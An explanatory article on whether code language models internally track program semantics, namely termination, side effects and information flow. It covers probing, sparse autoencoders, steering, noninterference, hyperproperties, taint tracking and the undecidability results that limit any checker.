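# Do code models internally track semantic properties such as termination, side effects and information flow?

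## What would it mean for a model to track what a program does?

A code model is a language model whose training data include source code, with or without ordinary prose, so today's general chatbots and coding agents are code models. They complete, explain, translate and repair programs, and for several years researchers have looked inside them to find out what information about a program they hold while they work. Some of that information is about the text, such as where a bracket closes or which words are keywords. A harder question is whether, when a code model reads a function, anything inside the model corresponds to how the function behaves, including whether it will ever finish, what it will change elsewhere, and what its outputs reveal.

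The question matters in practice because people no longer draft much of their code themselves. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, a developer proposes a change as a "pull request", which a reviewer accepts, adjusts or rejects. More than 40% of the pull requests of September 2026 began with a draft by an AI agent, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes the figure from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on the site. The figure counts pull requests with a detectable agent draft, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a floor. Reviewers facing that volume will rely on automated checks, many of them built on code models, so it matters whether those models track what a program does or only how its code looks.

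### Text and behaviour

Computer scientists separate a program's syntax, meaning its text and the grammar that the text obeys, from its semantics, meaning what happens when a computer runs it. A short Python function shows how far the two can drift apart:

```python
log = []

def f(n, secret):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n - 2
        steps = steps + 1
    if secret:
        log.append(steps)
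    return steps
```

The function takes a whole number `n`, subtracts 2 until it reaches exactly 1, and returns the number of subtractions. Given 7, it goes through 5 and 3 to 1 and returns 3. Given 4, it goes to 2, 0, −2 and so on, so it never reaches 1 and never stops. The same happens with every even number and with odd numbers below 1.

If the loop ends and `secret` is true, `f` also appends the count to `log`, a list outside the function that stays changed after `f` returns. This is a side effect, meaning something a function does, besides returning a value, that is visible outside it.

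Suppose that `secret` records whether a patient tested positive, and that a colleague may read `log` but not the patient's file. The call returns the same number for either test result, but `log` grows only if the patient tested positive. A colleague who sees that `log` has grown therefore learns the result without seeing `secret`.

Halting, writing to the list and leaking the secret are semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does when run. Two programs with the same behaviour therefore share them, and the text can be a poor guide to them. Changing one symbol, `!=` to `>`, makes `f` halt on every whole number. Changing `if secret` to `if n` stops the leak, because `n` is always 1 by that point and `f` now writes to the list on every call that finishes. Experimenters can use small changes like these, which flip one semantic property and leave most of the text alone, as counterfactual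 edits to test a model. A model that tracks behaviour should respond to them, while one that relies on the text's appearance will tend to miss them.

Conversely, renaming `secret` to `verbose` throughout leaves the behaviour unchanged but removes a reader's strongest hint that something confidential is involved. The name was a surface cue, a feature of the text that correlates with a semantic property without determining it. A model that flagged `f` because of the word "secret" would be right about `f` but would miss the identical leak in the renamed version.

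### Why training on text leaves the question open

A language model learns mostly by predicting text. It receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable, without running any of the programs in the text.

A model can predict much of a program's text from surface patterns. After `steps = steps +`, the next token is nearly always `1`, whatever the function is for. But suppose a programmer follows `f` with the test `assert f(7, False) == 3`. A model that did not see `f` in training can predict the final `3` reliably only by working out what `f` does. Training a model to predict text therefore pushes it, at least sometimes, to compute what programs do.

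Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about whether this pressure is enough. That year, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system to learn to do a compiler's job from raw source code alone, because the code contains no information about how to interpret it. They also raised the objection that programmers write tests, which contain examples of inputs and outputs.

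Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) made the reply precise in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They gave an idealised learner an oracle that, for any two expressions in any surrounding code, correctly reports whether they have the same value there. This is more information than any set of tests provides. If every expression in a language keeps one value wherever it appears, as `2+6` does in arithmetic, the learner can give each expression a number such that two expressions share a number exactly when they have the same value. To find the number, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to compare each with the expression, and records the position of the first one with the same value.

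The procedure fails for languages with variables, since `n` can stand for 7 in one place and 5 in another. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a family of languages based on Python that differ only in the value of one constant, M, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner can test whether 10 is less than M, whether 1,000 is, and so on. But no finite number of yes answers can settle whether M is infinite or just larger than every number tried so far.

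That limit is real, but it applies to a demanding goal, the error-free emulation of every language in a family built to be hard. A model that judged termination correctly for 95% of ordinary programs would fall short of the theorem's standard but still be very useful to a reviewer. More recently, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proved, for natural language, that systems trained on linguistic forms without their context learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. This difficulty applies only partly to programs, because the rules of Python determine what `f` does, whatever its author intended.

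The most capable models no longer learn from text alone, which also changes the premise of the dispute. CodeRL, one of the models in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* by Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), is an early example among code models. Its training used test cases to compute rewards, so the training signal depended partly on how programs behaved.

This is an empirical question, and the founding experiment is Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a model on programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. According to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), simple classifiers could then recover the current and future states of a program's execution from the numbers inside the model.

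### Hidden states and how researchers read them

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A 28-layer model reading a 60-token program produces 60 × 28 = 1,680 hidden states, not counting the initial vectors. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

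In models that generate text from left to right, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at the word `while` in `f` cannot reflect the body of the loop, which comes later, so a measurement of the whole function must include later tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives two common choices: the hidden state at the last token, which draws on everything before it, or the average over all the tokens of a response.

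If a layer represents semantics, functions that do the same thing should produce similar hidden states there even when their variable names or syntax differ. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) uses this as its criterion for a "concept layer", and tests it partly by renaming variables while leaving keywords and library names unchanged. By that standard, `f` and its `verbose` version should have similar hidden states, and the version with `>` should differ from both in whatever part of the hidden state concerns halting.

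The usual instrument for finding such a part is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. To build one for termination, a researcher collects many programs, labels each as halting or looping, feeds them to the model and stores one hidden state per program. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high for looping programs and low for halting ones. The score that counts is the score on programs the probe has never seen.

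Researchers often report that score as AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the probe gives three looping programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two halting programs scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The looping program scores higher in five of the six possible looping-halting pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Conveniently, researchers can calculate AUROC without choosing a cut-off between "looping" and "halting".

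A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from hidden states better than suitable baselines can. The choice of baselines matters a good deal, because a probe can also learn a task from its own training data. In a typical case, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) reports probes trained on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Wiryadi tried different layers and different ways of pooling the tokens, and put all code from each project in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not score well by recognising a project. On 152 test functions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 across five models.

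Probes need labels, and they find only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without them. It is a second, separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

Here each d is a direction (a vector of the same length as h), and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many directions at once. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate a direction and tries to name it. If a direction were active on endless loops and nearly inactive elsewhere, it might represent non-termination. The name is still the researcher's interpretation, and the dictionary may not contain a direction that clearly matches the property.

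Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe hidden states, whereas an intervention edits them during a run to test whether the model's behaviour changes as the property predicts. Steering is the simplest kind of intervention. For example, a researcher might average the model's hidden states over many looping programs and subtract the average over halting programs to get a direction v. While the model reads a new program, the researcher adds αv to every hidden state at a chosen layer, where α sets the size of the change. If the model's answer changes from "this halts" to "this loops forever", and random directions of the same length have no such effect, then v probably matters to how the model reaches its answer.

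### Correct answers, decodability and use

The claim that a model tracks termination can mean that the model correctly answers questions about whether programs halt, that a probe can decode halting from its hidden states, or that the model uses an internal representation of halting to produce its output. These claims require different evidence, and each can be true when the next is false.

A model asked whether `f(4, False)` finishes may write out 4, 2, 0, −2 and correctly infer from the trend that the function never stops. The answer may come entirely from these written steps, with no information about halting in the model's hidden states before it began to write. There is some evidence that models can perform better without better internal structure. Anand and colleagues examined attention, the weights with which each token draws on the others, in models with up to 3.7 billion parameters.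 CodeRL wrote markedly better code than the model it was built from, but its attention did not capture the relations between pieces of code any better. Fine-tuned and larger models showed no advantage on this measure either, even where they did better on benchmarks. These models are small and old by today's standards, and a relation missing from attention could be present in a form that the method does not detect. The finding is therefore a reason not to infer internal structure from scores, but it does not prove that the structure is absent.

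Wiryadi's experiment shows that a property can be decoded from a model even when the model doesn't answer correctly. Wiryadi tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of kinds absent from their training data, each of which a programmer had repaired by changing a single function. The probes ranked the flawed function above its repaired version in 61 to 67% of cases, which is modest but better than chance for all five models. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the same models gave the same word for both functions in 72 to 97% of cases. Part of the gap arises because a one-word answer is coarse. When Wiryadi used the models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of the written word, and allowed step-by-step reasoning, the probe still scored higher on every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

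Decodability without use is harder to demonstrate, but Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They gave models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit, and trained a probe at each layer to read that digit from the last hidden state. Then they copied the same hidden state into a second run, where the prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own layers could use it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across sixteen models, the gap ranged from 24 to 42%. For some programs, the probe found the answer but the model's own layers could not use it at any depth.

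The gap also helped explain why models often give different answers for a loop and for the same computation written out line by line. Chen and colleagues found that the answer became readable at a similar depth in both versions, but that the versions differed afterwards, as the answer was converted into a form the model could use. The transplant is a strict test, because the second prompt leaves out the hidden states of other tokens, which later layers can also use in an ordinary run. Even so, a probe's success at some layer does not establish that the model relies on what the probe has read there.

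The running example suggests a way to test whether a model uses information about termination. A researcher could ask the model whether `f` and the version with `>` each halt when `n` is 4, then copy hidden states from the model's run on one program into its run on the other. The programs differ by one symbol, so the copy should transfer little besides the difference in behaviour. If the model's answer switches, it was probably using the information in those states. It could still be wrong about many programs. For example, it might rely on an internal signal that amounts to "this loop counts down, so it will end", which is true of most loops that look like the one in `f` but false of `f` itself.

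## What exactly are termination, side effects and information flow?

To test whether a model represents halting by copying hidden states between two versions of `f`, a researcher must know which version halts on which inputs. Everyday descriptions of termination, side effects and information flow are too loose to supply such labels. They leave unclear whether a function that crashes has halted, whether changing a list that belongs to the caller is a side effect, and how a log that stays empty can reveal a secret. Computer scientists settle these cases by treating a program as a machine that moves from one state to the next.

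### Programs as transition systems

A program's state is everything that can affect what it does next: the line about to run, the value of every variable, and the contents of every list, file or other object the program can access. The rules of the programming language determine which state follows which. The states and the steps between them form a transition system, and a run is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state. A program that makes no random choices and doesn't depend on timing has exactly one run from each starting state.

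These are two runs of `f`, both with `n` = 5 and an empty log:

| Point in the run | `f(5, True)` | `f(5, False)` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | n = 5, steps = 0, log = [] | n = 5, steps = 0, log = [] |
| After one pass | n = 3, steps = 1, log = [] | n = 3, steps = 1, log = [] |
| After two passes | n = 1, steps = 2, log = [] | n = 1, steps = 2, log = [] |
| After the `if` | log = [2] | log = [] |
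| Value returned | 2 | 2 |

The steps a program takes depend on the language as well as the text. Python's whole numbers have no size limit, so `f(-1, False)` counts down forever. In Java, a 32-bit `int` that is decremented past its lowest value wraps round to its highest, so the same loop would reach 1 after 2,147,483,647 subtractions and stop.

The simplest properties can be judged one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of permitted runs, which a program satisfies if all its runs belong to the set. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Halting and the absence of side effects are trace properties, but information flow is not.

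### Termination

A program halts on an input if its run from that input reaches a state in which the program has finished. It terminates if it halts on every input:

- `f` halts on x: there is a number k such that the run from x has finished after k steps.
- `f` terminates: for every x there is a number k such that the run from x has finished after k steps.

The original `f` halts on 5 but not on 4, so it does not terminate. The version with `>` terminates because its loop makes (n − 1)/2 passes, rounded up, when n is greater than 1, and none otherwise. No single k covers every input, but the definition allows a different k for each input.

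If a run finishes, the program halts on that input, but a run that is still going after a million steps doesn't show that the program loops forever, because it might stop at the next step. To show that `f` loops on 4, one has to argue about all the later states at once. Subtracting 2 from an even number leaves an even number, so `n` never equals 1. To prove termination, one usually finds a quantity that decreases on every pass of the loop and cannot decrease forever, such as the distance from `n` down to 1 in the version with `>`. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

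Anyone labelling programs also has to decide how to treat runs that end in an error. The call `f("5", True)` fails at the first subtraction because Python cannot subtract a number from text. Most definitions count this as halting because the run ends. A researcher can also exclude such calls by restricting the inputs, here to whole numbers for `n` and true or false for `secret`.

A program that makes random choices can have several runs from the same starting state. For example, a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads could halt on any toss, but it also has a run in which every toss is tails and it never halts. "Some run halts" and "every run halts" are therefore different properties, and Clarkson and Schneider note that the first is not a trace property.

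### Side effects, purity and aliasing

A function call has a side effect if it reads input, produces output, exits by raising an exception instead of returning a value, or changes state that the rest of the program or the outside world can reach. Assigning new values to its parameters or local variables, or changing objects that it creates and keeps to itself, is not a side effect. Reading input counts because the next read gets something different.

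By this definition `steps = steps + 1` is not a side effect, because `steps` disappears when `f` returns. As with halting, whether `f` has a side effect can vary from call to call. For example, `f(5, True)` has one but `f(5, False)` does not. People normally say a function has a side effect if at least one possible call to it does.

Whether a function appears to have a side effect also depends on when one checks the program's state. Suppose a function appends an item to `log` and removes it before returning. Comparing the states before and after the call shows no change, but another part of the program running concurrently could have read the item.

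A function is pure if it has no side effects and its return value depends only on its arguments. The second condition excludes a function that returns `len(log)`, which changes nothing but can return different values at different times. A practical test of purity is whether a programmer can replace a call with its result without changing the program's behavior. Replacing `f(5, False) + f(5, False)` with `2 + 2` passes this test. Replacing `f(5, True) + f(5, True)` with `2 + 2` fails because it leaves the log empty when it should end as `[2, 2]`. Definitions differ on endless loops. Some language designers count possible non-termination as an effect, because deleting an unused call to `f(4, False)` turns a program that hangs into one that finishes.

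Side effects would be easy to find if every write named the thing it changed. Aliasing, in which two names refer to one object, prevents this:

```python
def add_zero(items):
    recent = items
    recent.append(0)
    return len(recent)
```

Every name in this function is local, but calling it still adds an item to the caller's list, because in Python `recent = items` gives the list a second name rather than copying it. Changing that line to `recent = list(items)` makes a copy and removes the side effect.

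Sometimes the function's text alone doesn't provide the answer. For example, a function that appends to a list `a` and then returns the length of a list `b` gives a different result if the caller passes the same list for both.

In lower-level languages, a write to one variable can change an unrelated one. *WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C function that stores a move on an 8-by-8 game board. The function checks that both coordinates are below 8 but not that they are at least 0. In WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers and elsewhere, a negative coordinate can make the function overwrite neighbouring text that the program treats as trusted and later executes. Declaring the coordinates as unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, removes the problem.

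An effect system makes effects visible by recording them in a function's type. An ordinary type for `f` says that it takes a whole number and a truth value and returns a whole number. An effect system adds a list of what else may happen:

f : (int, bool) → int ! {write log, loop forever}

A compiler can build the list from the parts of the function. An assignment to a local variable adds nothing, an append to `log` adds "write log", and a call adds the effects of the function it calls. For an `if`, the compiler combines the effects of both branches. The list covers everything the function might do, but it can also include things the function never does. For example, `if False: log.append(steps)` would still add "write log". For `add_zero`, the compiler has to work out that `recent` and `items` may be the same object before it can record a write to `items`. Java's `throws` clauses are a limited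 version of this idea, listing certain exceptions. The research language Koka tracks console output, exceptions and possible non-termination.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information flows from an input to an output when changing the input can change the output. In an explicit flow, the program copies a secret, or something computed from it, to a place that others can see. Adding the line `log.append(secret)` to `f` would create an explicit flow.

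The actual `f` has an implicit flow, in which the secret determines which instructions run. Anyone who reads the log can learn the test result, whether or not there is a new entry. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives the example of a program that sets a public variable to 0 and then changes it to 1 only if a secret number is odd. If the number is even, the program doesn't write to the variable again, but anyone who finds a 0 there still learns that the number is even.

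Such leaks occur in ordinary software. *Type-Based Enforcement of Non-Interference for Choreographic Programming* (Bertoni, Giallorenzo and Peressotti, 2026) describes a password-recovery page that replies "email sent" if an address belongs to an account and "unknown user" if it does not. The page never transmits the result of its check, but a stranger can use it to learn who has an account. Replying "check your inbox" in both cases removes the leak. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that exceptions can also carry implicit flows. In Python, the line `1 / secret` raises a division error exactly when `secret` is false.

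### Noninterference

By the standard definition, called noninterference, a program leaks no secret information if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for systems with several users, where it means that one group's commands have no effect on what another group can see.

To apply the idea to a program, one first sorts its inputs and outputs into public and secret. In `f`, `n` and the initial log are public inputs and `secret` is a secret one, while the return value and the final log are public outputs. Write s ≈ t when two states agree on everything public. Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, a set of lectures, gives two forms of the definition. The termination-insensitive form compares only runs that finish:

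For all starting states s and t, if s ≈ t and the runs from s and t halt in s′ and t′ respectively, then s′ ≈ t′.

The termination-sensitive form also requires the secret to have no influence on whether the program halts:

For all starting states s and t with s ≈ t, either both runs halt, in states s′ and t′ with s′ ≈ t′, or neither halts.

The two runs in the first table show that `f` violates both forms. They start with the same `n` and log and return the same number, but one ends with `[2]` in the log and the other with an empty log. If the colleague could see only the return value, `f` would satisfy both forms. The endless loop at `n` = 4 is not a leak, because it happens whether `secret` is true or false.

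Replacing `log.append(steps)` with `while True: pass`, a loop that does nothing forever, shows the difference between the two forms. Now `f(5, False)` returns 2 and `f(5, True)` never returns. The termination-insensitive form compares only runs that finish, and no pair it compares has different public outputs, so the program passes that form but fails the termination-sensitive one.

Researchers often accept the weaker form because it is easier to check. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, shows that this form can let through more than one bit per run when a program prints as it goes. Researchers had often said that it reveals at most whether the program halted, which is one bit. The paper's example prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop right after printing the secret number, so the last number on the screen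 is the secret. The analysers Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Examiner all accept programs of this kind.

Askarov and colleagues also extend the weaker form to programs that produce output as they run. They prove that a program satisfying it cannot reliably leak a secret much faster than by counting through the possible values. This protects a random 128-bit key but not a four-digit PIN, which has only 10,000 possible values.

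A stronger observer might also time the program. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a popular policy for cryptographic code that treats the condition of every branch and the address of every memory access as visible to the attacker. Under that policy, a program leaks information if it branches on a secret, even if both branches do nothing.

Whether a program leaks therefore depends on a policy that specifies which inputs are secret and what the observer can see, and the code may not contain that policy. Many programs also reveal part of a secret on purpose. Chong's examples include a receipt that shows the last four digits of a credit card. Strict noninterference forbids this, so practical definitions allow exceptions for information that the owner has agreed to release. A researcher who asks a model whether `f` leaks has to supply the policy in the prompt, because otherwise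 the model has little evidence of it except the name `secret`.

The same formula covers the integrity of data as well as its secrecy. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" gives the rule that untrusted inputs cannot change trusted data, and the faulty board game breaks this rule.

### Small edits that separate the properties

These definitions determine how each one-line edit to `f` affects each property. In the table, "leak" means a violation of noninterference, assuming the colleague can see both the log and the return value.

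| Edit to `f` | Halts on every whole number? | Side effect? | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes, when `secret` is true | Yes, in the log |
| Rename `secret` to `verbose` | No | Yes, when `verbose` is true | Yes, in the log |
| `!=` to `>` | Yes | Yes, when `secret` is true | Yes, in the log |
| `if secret` to `if True` | No | Yes, in every call that halts | No |
| `log.append(steps)` to `pass` | No | No | No |
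| `log.append(steps)` to `steps = 0` | No | No | Yes, in the return value |
| `log.append(steps)` to `while True: pass` | No | No, unless looping counts | Only in whether `f` halts |

In the original `f`, the leak happens through the side effect. A researcher who tested a probe only on the original and the version with `pass` could not tell whether the probe had detected leaks or just list writes. The other two edits separate these properties, because the edit to `if True` leaves a side effect without a leak, and the edit to `steps = 0` leaves a leak without a side effect.

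Even these edits leave surface cues. Changing the condition to `if True` removes the word `secret` from the body of the function, and a model could respond to its absence. Writing `if secret or True` keeps the word and still removes the leak, because the condition is always true.

### Why a leak takes two runs

The edits also show that noninterference is not a trace property. A trace property is defined by a list of permitted runs, and a program has the property exactly when all its runs are on the list. The versions with `if True` and `pass` are both secure, so if noninterference were a trace property, its list would contain all their runs. But `f` goes through exactly the same states as the first version when `secret` is true, and the same states as the second when `secret` is false. All runs of `f` would therefore be on the list, and `f` would count as secure even though it is not.

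Clarkson and Schneider call properties of this more general kind hyperproperties. If T is the set of a program's runs, a trace property P holds when T is a subset of P, so one can check each run separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and it holds when T as a whole is a member of H. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes requirements about knowledge and robustness in this class, along with information flow. Half of the definition of purity is also a hyperproperty, because it requires any two calls with the same arguments to return the same value, whatever the rest of the state contains.

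Two finished runs are enough to refute the termination-insensitive form, as the pair with `n` = 5 does for `f`. The termination-sensitive form can be harder to refute, because one of the two runs may never end, and watching it for a finite time can't show that it never will.

Removing runs from a program can make it violate a hyperproperty, for example by creating a leak, but never a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Under a definition that asks only whether the set of possible outputs depends on the secret, the system is secure, since 0 and 1 are always both possible. If a programmer implements it by always choosing the third option, they have only removed possible runs, but the program now prints the secret every time.

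To detect the leak, a code model therefore has to compare what `f` does when `secret` is true with what it does when `secret` is false. Simulating one execution correctly is not enough.

### Data dependence and taint tracking

Programmers often approximate information flow by following data through a program. A value has a data dependence on any value the program uses to compute it. Compilers record these dependences as chains from the place where a variable receives a value to the places that use it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these def-use chains in *Unveiling the Power of Intermediate Representations for Static Analysis*. In `f`, `secret` decides whether the number appears in the log, but the number comes from `steps`, and no def-use chain leads to it from `secret`.

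The opposite error is to treat a data dependence as a leak. The line `log.append(secret * 0)` uses the secret to compute what it appends, but it appends 0 whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks.

Taint tracking is a security technique based on data dependence. It marks values from a sensitive source, marks anything the program computes from them, and raises an alarm if a marked value reaches a forbidden place. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues) describes what it tracks as explicit flows. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) contrasts it with full information-flow control, which also follows control flow. A typical taint tracker therefore raises no alarm on `f` and raises a false alarm on `secret * 0`.

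Scherer and colleagues note that the term is not used uniformly. Some trackers also mark whatever a program writes after branching on a secret. This catches `f(5, True)`, where the append happens inside the branch. A tracker that analyzes only the actual run still misses `f(5, False)`, because there is no write to mark.

Stricter checkers avoid this by forbidding any public write that depends on a secret branch, but they reject some safe programs. Scherer and colleagues give the example of a server function that uses a secret session ID, if a request carries one, and then overwrites it with zeros before an untrusted component reads the memory. The function's writes to memory depend on a secret branch, but the component reads zeros either way. Their analyser, Wanilla, can accept such code because it compares the values that different runs produce.

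These differences affect experiments on models as well as security tools. A probe trained on labels from a taint tracker learns to predict data dependence. It may do so very accurately and still miss the leak in `f`.

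## What does undecidability rule out, and what does it leave open?

Even a probe trained on perfect labels would misjudge some programs, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and later results extended it to side effects and information flow. These theorems rule out a checker that is always right, but a checker can still be right about nearly every program that people write.

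### The halting problem

Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns an answer, and that the answer is `True` exactly when program `p` halts on input `x`. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as an input. Anyone could then write this:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it enters the endless loop if `halts` returns `True` and finishes at once if `halts` returns `False`. `halts` is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it never makes a mistake, so no such function can exist.

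The proof makes no assumption about how `halts` works, so it covers neural networks as well as hand-written tools. But it assumes unlimited memory. On a machine with finite memory, one could decide whether a program halts by running it until it either halts or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. This is impractical because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶.

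### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns a program's behaviour, meaning what it returns and changes, not how long it takes. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) lists memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among the properties Rice's theorem covers. Whether `f(7, False)` halts within 1,000 steps is a question about running time, and it is decidable because one can run the call for 1,000 steps and look.

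The proof turns any test for a semantic property into a test for halting. Let `g` be the version of `f` with `>`, which terminates, has a side effect and leaks `secret`. For any program `p` and input `x`, one can write:

```python
def built(n, secret):
    run_quietly(p, x)
    return g(n, secret)
```

Here `run_quietly` runs `p` on `x` in isolation and discards any output or error. If `p` halts on `x`, `built` goes on to do what `g` does, so it terminates, has a side effect and leaks. If `p` runs forever on `x`, `built` never gets past its first line, so it does none of these things. An algorithm that could detect even one of the three properties in every program would therefore reveal whether `p` halts on `x`.

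The argument works for any other semantic property if `g` differs on that property from a program that loops forever on every input. Such a `g` exists whenever the property is non-trivial.

### Which verdicts can have a witness?

Although all three properties are undecidable, some are harder than others. To look for a side effect, one can run a function on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, and so on. If any call has a side effect, this search will eventually find it. A similar search over pairs of inputs that agree on everything public will find any two runs that finish with different public outputs. These searches fail only when there is nothing to find, because they then never end.

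Termination is harder, because running a program can't confirm that it halts on every one of infinitely many inputs, or show that it loops forever on one. A program terminates if for every input x there is a number k such that the program halts on x within k steps. An algorithm can check that last condition for any given x and k. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₂ ("pi-two").

Termination on every input is Π₂-complete, so any statement of the form "for every x there is a k that meets a checkable condition" is equivalent to the termination of some program. The program reads x and tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the condition holds. For example, there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) exactly when a program that reads x and searches for a twin pair above x halts for every x. Even with an oracle for whether a program halts on a given input, no algorithm could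 decide termination on every input for all programs.

Termination-sensitive noninterference is equally hard to decide. Consider a function that, if `secret` is true, runs some program `p` on the public input `n` and discards any output. It then returns 0 whatever the value of `secret`. The function satisfies noninterference in this sense exactly when `p` terminates.

The difficulty of a property determines whether a verdict can always come with a witness, a finite object that a separate checker can use to confirm the verdict. The table uses "leak" in the termination-insensitive sense.

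| Verdict | Possible witness | Available in every true case? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts on a given input | The finished run | Yes |
| Loops forever on a given input | A description of states that the run enters and never leaves | No |
| Has a side effect | An input and the run up to the effect | Yes |
| Has no side effect | A proof covering all inputs | No |
| Leaks | Two finished runs | Yes |
| Does not leak | A proof covering all pairs of runs | No |
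| Terminates | A quantity that keeps decreasing and must run out | No |
| Does not terminate | An input and a witness that the program loops on it | No |

A "no" means that no single checkable format covers every true case. If such a format existed for programs that never halt, an algorithm could search at the same time for a finished run and for a witness, in that format, that the program runs forever. One of the searches would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem.

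Many individual loops have witnesses. In the tests by Sultan and colleagues, which follow the rules of a software-verification competition, a model that declares a C program non-terminating must also supply a witness, in the form of a graph of program states that contains a cycle. In one example, a variable `i` starts between −5 and 5 and reaches 0, after which the loop runs forever. A separate program can usually check such a graph in under a second.

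### A frozen model with a probe

A model with fixed weights, a linear probe and a cut-off together form an algorithm. For any program, this algorithm carries out a finite number of additions and multiplications, then returns "halts" or "loops". By Turing's theorem, it must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it made only finitely many errors, adding a list of exceptions would produce an algorithm that is always right, which the theorem rules out. Retraining or enlarging the model produces a new algorithm with its own infinite set of errors. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of probes for side effects and leaks.

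Turing's proof shows how to build a program that a given probe misjudges, by replacing `halts` in `contrary` with the model and probe. Written out in full, this program contains the model's weights, which take up 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. That is far more than the model accepts as input, so the probe can't be run on the full program. But anyone with access to the probe could write a version in a few lines that loads the weights from a file or calls the probe over a network.

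A model that reasons in writing first can also answer "unknown" or keep writing indefinitely. Whatever its design, a checker must sometimes give a wrong answer, decline to answer or fail to finish.

### Finite windows and ordinary programs

The theorems concern all programs, however long, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example. Only finitely many programs fit in any window, so there is a finite table that lists the correct verdict for each one. The table would be enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of just 60 tokens.

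Even if size were no obstacle, no algorithm could produce the correct table for every window length, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, describe the same situation for circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates that handles inputs of one fixed length. A family of circuits can "solve" undecidable problems if a designer may choose a separate circuit for each length. The circuit for length n only has to store one bit recording whether the nth program halts, though there is no general way to find that bit. Likewise, some setting of a large enough model's weights gives the right answer for every program that fits in its window, but no training procedure can find such a setting for every window size.

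A single number could replace the whole table, namely the largest number of steps that any halting program of the given length takes. Any program still running after that many steps will run forever. But as program length increases, this number grows faster than any function an algorithm can compute. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that the number is 47,176,870 for five-state, two-symbol Turing machines (very simple idealised computers) that start with empty memory.

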